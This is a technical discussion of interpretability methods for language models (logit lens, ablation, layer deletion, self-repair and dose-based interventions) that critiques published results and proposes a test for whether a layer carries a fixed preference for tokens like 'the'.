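In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that late layers can suppress a correct answer. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models did little better than guessing. Yet at most layers, linear classifiers recovered the count from the state at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy. The classifiers were less accurate at the position where the model answers.

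To find out where the models lose the answer, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap

P(model's answer) − P(correct answer)

on about 100 prompts per model that the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last layer's MLP, 9 in the last layer's attention and 8 in the last MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the late growth came from the last MLP, at about 7.5 points. They conclude that these components suppress the correct count.

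The measure doesn't really support that. On a prompt that the model gets wrong, the gap must be positive at the output, and it must be close to zero in early layers, where the lens gives both digits almost no probability. It therefore has to grow somewhere, even if no layer lowers the correct answer's probability. For example, if a layer raises the model's answer from 0.30 to 0.50 and the correct one from 0.20 to 0.25, the gap grows by 15 points although the correct answer has become more probable. The lens readings also include the rescaling effect described above. And the classifiers show that the states contain the count, but not that any layer has raised the correct digit's score, which must happen before a later layer can suppress it.

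The results for Qwen2.5-3B may be better evidence of a token preference. It answers "1" to almost every question, so its last layers could be adding a fixed bonus to "1" on counting prompts. Llama-3.2-3B spreads its answers almost evenly over the three digits. A direct test would take the last layer's contribution to "1", subtract its average contribution to "2" and "3", and average the result separately for prompts whose correct count is 1, 2 or 3. If the three averages were about equally positive, the layer would favour "1" whatever the word. Datta and colleagues did not report this comparison, but they used a similar difference in logits in other experiments.

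### Forbidden words

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) uses direct logit attribution to study word suppression. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 2,500 questions, such as what the capital of France is, in one word each, and was told not to give the obvious answer. It still gave the forbidden word in 44% of its answers when that word's probability without the instruction was at least 80%, and in 5% when that probability was below 20%.

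Rana calls a prompt a failure if the model's most likely answer contains the forbidden word. For the prompts with a strong pull towards that word, these were the last layer's contributions to its logit:

| | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Successes (465 prompts) | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Failures (438 prompts) | +12.4 | −0.8 |

In both groups, the MLP raises the forbidden word's score and attention lowers it. Without the instruction, their contributions are nearly identical in the two groups. With the instruction, some difference between the groups is inevitable because a failure requires the forbidden word to have a high score, but where the difference arises is informative. In the last layer, the MLP accounts for 2.7 points of it and attention for only 0.4.

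The MLP's large positive values seem to conflict with *The Hydra Effect*, in which late MLPs often lower the leading token's score. Qwen's late MLPs raise the forbidden word's score even without the instruction, when the word leads easily. The two models may differ, but Rana also projects onto the token's own vector without centring, whereas McGrath and colleagues centre their logits. If Qwen's last MLP raises every token's score by several points, part of the +9.7 has no effect on the prediction. Comparing the MLP's effect on the forbidden word with its effect on the model's second choice would settle this.

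Rana also ran each question without the instruction and copied the state at the answering position into the run with the instruction, replacing the state after one layer at a time. On prompts where the model had followed the instruction, replacing the state after any of the first 18 layers changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. Replacing it after layer 24 or 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07, after layer 26 by 0.24, and after layer 27, the last, by 0.38.

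Replacing the final state reproduces the output of the run without the instruction, so the 0.38 for layer 27 is just the average difference between the two runs and is not evidence about that layer. The figures for earlier layers are more informative. If we replace the state after layer 25 with the one from the run without the instruction, the last two layers can still read the instruction from earlier positions, and they remove most of the extra probability. Most of the suppression can therefore happen in those two layers. They suppress whichever word the prompt forbids, "Paris" in one case and "beans" in another, so this too depends on the word's role in the prompt and is not a preference against particular tokens.

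## Changing layers to test whether a preference is real

Direct logit attribution measures how much a layer adds to a token's score, but that addition also affects what later layers compute. To find out whether "the" would become less probable without layer 10's contribution, we have to remove that contribution and run the later layers again.

### Ways to change a layer

The usual interventions run the model normally up to some layer l, make a change there, and let the later layers work with the result:

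- Skipping the layer passes the incoming state h_l directly to the next layer. This is the same as replacing the layer's whole update with zero.
- Mean ablation replaces the update with ū_l, the layer's average update over many contexts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the update that the layer made in an unrelated text.
- Swapping two neighbours runs layer l+1 first and gives its output to layer l. Both layers still contribute, but each receives a kind of input that it never received in training.
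- Patching replaces the entire state after layer l with the state from another run. This also replaces everything that the embedding and the earlier layers put there, so it tests the state and not layer l alone.

A layer's update in context c has a fixed part and a response to the text:

u_l(c) = ū_l + r_l(c)

The interventions on a single update treat the two parts differently:

| Change | Fixed part | Response to the text |
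|---|---|---|
| Skip the layer | gone | gone |
| Mean ablation | stays | gone |
| Resample ablation | stays | comes from another text |
| Subtract ū_l | gone | stays |

If a layer pushes every state towards "the", that push is in the fixed part of the layer's output, ū_l. Mean ablation and resampling can't detect the push because they leave it in place. Skipping the layer removes both the push and the layer's response to the input, so a drop in the probability of "the" could come from losing either one. Of these interventions, only subtracting ū_l removes the push and keeps the response.

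Belrose and colleagues prefer mean ablation to zeroing because of this fixed part. They ablate single directions in the state, not whole layers. For a direction e of length 1 and a mean state h̄, the formula is

h′ = h + [(h̄ − h) · e] e

which sets the state's value along e to its average. Zeroing a value that the model depends on as a constant would do great damage, and the direction would seem to hold important information about the text when it holds none. For most research the constant is a nuisance, but for token preferences it is the thing to study.

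### A test for one layer

We can turn these interventions into a test of token preference. This version is a proposal:

1. On one set of documents, average layer l's update over all positions to get ū_l.
2. Choose one position in each of a second set of documents and record the model's output p_c there.
3. Run the model again, subtract ū_l from the state after layer l at that position, and record the new output p′_c.
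4. Average both outputs over the documents and calculate log₂[p̄(v) / p̄′(v)] for each token. A value of +1 means that the layer's average update doubles the token's average probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random vectors of the same length as ū_l.
6. Repeat the whole test for every other layer.

Subtracting ū_l at only one position keeps the test simple. If we subtracted it everywhere, attention would also bring altered states from earlier positions into the prediction.

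The well-informed predictor from the base-rate example gives "the" a probability of 81% in 5 contexts out of 100 and 1% in the rest. If one layer adds 2 points to the logit of "the" in every context, and removing them doesn't change what later layers add, then removing them lowers the 81% to 37% and the 1% to 0.14%. The average falls from 5% to 2%, a log-ratio of 1.35 bits. The log-odds fall by 2.9 bits in every context, but the average probability changes less because "the" remains fairly likely in the contexts that favour it most.

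Random vectors are a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they barely overlap with the directions that the model uses. Almost any real update will have a larger effect. A stricter control is the difference between two of the layer's updates in unrelated contexts, scaled to the length of ū_l. The comparison with other layers tests whether the push is specific to layer 10, which it isn't if subtracting any layer's average update lowers "the" by about the same amount. The results also need the statistical controls described earlier, such as resampling whole documents.

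### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Published experiments that change whole layers mostly measure how well the model works afterwards. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied 16 models from families including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen. Without retraining, they deleted one layer at a time and, separately, swapped one pair of adjacent layers at a time. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, and changes to the early and final layers did the most damage. On three standard benchmarks, changing the first or last layer was generally catastrophic, while changing a middle layer had little effect.

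The percentages compare accuracy, so they don't mean that 72 to 95% of the individual predictions stayed the same. A model could lose some correct predictions and gain others.

Without the first layer, the models' predictions had very high entropy and did not collapse onto the same token every time. The later layers therefore don't seem to prefer any one token strongly enough for it to dominate when the first layer is missing, though they could still have a weaker preference.

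Belrose and colleagues deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia-6.9B in turn and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. This seems to conflict with the importance of the final layers in the other study, but the models and measures differ, and the huge increase from deleting the first layer may make smaller increases look negligible.

A small rise in perplexity doesn't rule out a strong token preference. In the example above, subtracting the layer's average update cut the average probability of "the" by 60%, so the update had more than doubled it. If the model's probabilities were accurate before the change, and the other tokens kept their relative proportions, the loss would rise by only about 0.045 bits per token, or 3% in perplexity.

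Swapping two layers could show how much a preference depends on a layer's exact input. Lad and colleagues compared a swapped layer's output with its normal output and with the normal output of the layer it replaced. The same comparison would work for average updates. If a layer pushes towards "the" regardless of its input, its average update should still do so after the swap. Swapping is a poor way to remove a preference, though, because both layers keep running.

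They also took a block of five layers and ran each layer in it twice. When the block was in the second half of the network, the entropy of the prediction was consistently lower than in the unmodified model. They interpret this as evidence that late layers sharpen the prediction, partly by suppressing unlikely tokens. Repeating a layer should also roughly double any fixed push it gives towards particular tokens. If the layer favours "the", the average probability of "the" should rise further, which entropy doesn't measure.

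### Does the tuned lens rely on what the model uses?

A lens could also report a preference based on features of the state that have no effect on the output. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens for this problem:

1. Find the direction in a layer's states whose ablation changes the lens's distribution most, as measured by KL divergence.
2. Find the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and continue in this way.
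3. Ablate each direction in the model itself, at all positions, and measure how much the final output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a strong influence on the lens but little on the model.

In a second check, on Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues compared which tokens gain or lose probability in the lens's predictions and in the model's output when a layer's state is changed. At each layer, they took the ten most influential directions and replaced the state's values along them with values from another text, one position at a time. They then compared the changes in log-probability, giving less weight to rare tokens. These changes agreed better at later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

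These results are good evidence that the tuned lens decodes context, but they don't validate its average probabilities. Both checks leave the fixed part of the state in place, and neither changes the lens's constant b_l. The lens would therefore pass both checks even if all the common words it shows in the early layers came from b_l.

### Steering the predicted token

An intervention can add a preference for a token as well as remove one. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used 144 prompts, covering 12 months and 12 intervals, to ask the models which month comes a given number of months after another. They counted only the logits of the 12 months. Llama answered 95% of the prompts correctly, Mistral 85% and Qwen 70%.

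Haim and McNamee steered the answer in two ways. To change the starting month from May to June, they averaged the states at the month's position separately for prompts with May and prompts with June, then added the June average minus the May average at that position. To change the answer from July to August, they did the same at the last position, but grouped the prompts by which of those months the model answered. They measured how much the gap between the two answers' logits shifted.

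Changing the starting month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while changing the answer directly worked mainly in the last third. In those late layers, changing only the direction of the state at the last position was enough. Changing only its length had no effect at any depth.

The film-review states in Gupta and colleagues' work also determined the kind of label only when they came from later layers. An early state at the last position can apparently favour one answer without affecting the output much, because attention in later layers brings in the relevant information from other positions. If so, the common words that a lens shows in early layers may also have little effect on the output.

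The months experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. In the early layers, the last position probably holds little information about the answer, so the average states for "July" and "August" should hardly differ, and the vector that Haim and McNamee added there may have been too small. Adding vectors of the same length relative to the state at every layer would be a fairer comparison. Because they considered only the months, they would also have missed an intervention that made "the" the top token. They also steered between specific answers, which doesn't test a push that is the same in every context. They acknowledge that one class of tasks may not represent others.

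### Compensation by later layers

If we subtract layer 10's average update and the probability of "the" barely changes, layer 10 may have no preference for "the", or later layers may have compensated for the missing update. McGrath and colleagues found such compensation after removing whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, and called it the Hydra effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it after much smaller changes. They resampled the output of one attention head at a time in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of ordinary text, and ran similar tests on other models. They define self-repair as

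self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing this contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where their direct effect was greatest. The repair was usually incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose after the change.

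Part of the compensation comes from normalisation. If σ is the final normalisation's divisor before the change and σ′ the divisor afterwards, then with no other reaction

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the change in direct effect is −0.5, and the state becomes 2% shorter, so that σ/σ′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, for a net change of only −0.21. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation can make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

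This also affects the test for a token preference. The average state is the average embedding plus all the earlier layers' average updates, so ū_l probably points partly in the same direction as the states that contain it. If so, subtracting ū_l would shorten those states and favour whichever tokens already lead. A random vector doesn't control for this effect, because it is nearly perpendicular to the state and subtracting it would slightly lengthen the state instead. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which can change the state's length greatly, or freezing the normalisation during an ablation. Freezing the normalisation would work here too.

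Other compensation comes from neurons that were cancelling part of the deleted contribution, much as layer 3 of the invented model cancels layer 0's push. When the contribution is deleted, they stop cancelling it. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons in the last MLP. On over 40% of the tokens where a particular late head in Llama-7B mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

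Compensation may not need a dedicated mechanism. Rushing and Nanda speculate that many layers reduce whatever error remains in a provisional prediction, so a later layer could do some of the work of a deleted component. Belrose and colleagues found some evidence for this in Pythia-6.9B, where every layer's update pointed in a direction that lowers the loss at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with cosine similarities no larger than 0.05. Rushing and Nanda also mention evidence against the hypothesis. For example, the model doesn't seem to compensate for deleting heads that attend to the previous token.

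If removing layer 10 doesn't make "the" less probable, we can repeat the test while holding the updates of all later layers at their original values. If "the" then becomes less probable, layer 10 does push towards "the", but later layers compensate for its removal in the normal test. In that case, claim (b) holds for layer 10 but claim (c) does not.

### From deletion to dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components already counteract part of a signal in the unmodified model, in proportion to the signal's strength, rather than switching on in response to damage. On this account, deleting the signal leaves them with less to counteract.

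To test this, they varied the strength of a signal instead of deleting it. They used Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and every true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. If a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, its value at dose λ is

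a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

In each model, Ahmad and colleagues changed the one or two neurons that contributed most reliably to the verdict. At λ = 1 a neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = −1 it takes its partner's value, and at λ = 0 it takes the midpoint between the two. Setting λ to −1 reduced the right answer's lead by 53 to 57%.

At each dose, they measured how much another component r contributed to the right answer's lead. They did so by replacing that component's activation with its value on the partner statement, in the same altered model, and recording how much the lead shrank. They found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

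E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Suppose own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −1.5. The component's contribution is −1 at λ = 1, +0.5 at λ = 0 and +2 at λ = −1. Its response to the signal follows the same rule throughout, but an experiment that compared only λ = 1 and λ = 0 would seem to show the component compensating when the signal disappears.

Of the 81 components that the changed neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was positive for 16 of these and negative for 52. Ahmad and colleagues call the components with negative slopes counterweights. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, seven of ten attention heads followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

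The figure of 68 out of 81 is weaker evidence than it may seem. A reliable slope shows that a component responds to the signal, but not that the response is linear. The extra doses lie between the fitted ones, so they mainly confirm that the response is smooth, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. The response levels off beyond λ = −1. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose weights clearly promote or suppress words related to truth, and studied one task at one answer position. The proportion could be quite different for other components or in ordinary text.

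A negative slope also doesn't mean that the component opposed the right answer before the intervention. If own_r is 2 and γ_r is −1, the component offsets part of the signal but still contributes +1 to the right answer in the normal model. Some of the counterweights did oppose the answer from the start, including the one that Ahmad and colleagues feature for each model, but the count of 52 doesn't show that all of them did.

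They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. Both results can be right, because exchanging a neuron's activation for its partner's value need not shorten the state, whereas replacing a head's output on ordinary text usually does.

Zeroing is a particularly bad choice for a component with a large fixed part, because it moves the activation far outside the range in which the linear law held. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on a true statement and 9 on its false partner. On the dose scale, replacing the activation on the true statement with the average of 9.5 corresponds to λ = 0, while zeroing it corresponds to λ = −19.

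We could use doses to test for a token preference too, by adding or subtracting a quarter or half of ū_l instead of subtracting all of it, and measuring how the log-odds of "the" change. Small doses keep the model closer to its normal operation. If the layer's average update directly adds 2 points to "the", but the output changes at a rate of only 0.5 points per full dose, the rest of the model offsets three quarters of the direct effect.

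### Four explanations and their predictions

Changing a trained model can't replace retraining it from a new seed, although retraining takes so much compute that it is practical mainly for small models. A preference for frequent words should reappear after retraining, perhaps in a different layer, because word frequencies don't depend on the seed. A preference for an arbitrary token should probably shift to another token.

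The table below compares four explanations for a token that ranks high after some layer in many contexts. "Missing context" means that the lens defaults to common words when it can decode little else. "Standing role" means that the layer itself promotes the same tokens regardless of the text. A layer that lowers whichever token ranks first needs the separate check described earlier.

If a layer favours a token only in some contexts, such as exam questions, its average update should be calculated from those contexts alone. More than one explanation can be true at once, since a layer may really favour a token while the lens exaggerates how strongly.

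| Explanation | Change of lens | Shuffled contexts | Average update | Subtracting the average update | New seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens artefact | The preference disappears or moves to other tokens, unless both lenses make the same error | It often persists | No matching push | No larger effect than the controls | It may return with the same lens, perhaps for other tokens |
| Missing context | Common words lead only with lenses that fall back on averages | Common words still lead, and the output moves towards them too | No extra push needed | No larger effect than the controls | Common words lead again |
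| Conditional preference | It persists in the relevant contexts | It disappears if shuffling destroys the cue | A push in the relevant contexts only | The token loses probability in those contexts only | It probably returns if the training data caused it |
| Standing role of the layer | It persists if both lenses decode the state well | It persists | A similar push in most contexts | The token loses more probability than with the controls, unless later layers compensate | It probably returns for frequent words, but may move for arbitrary tokens |
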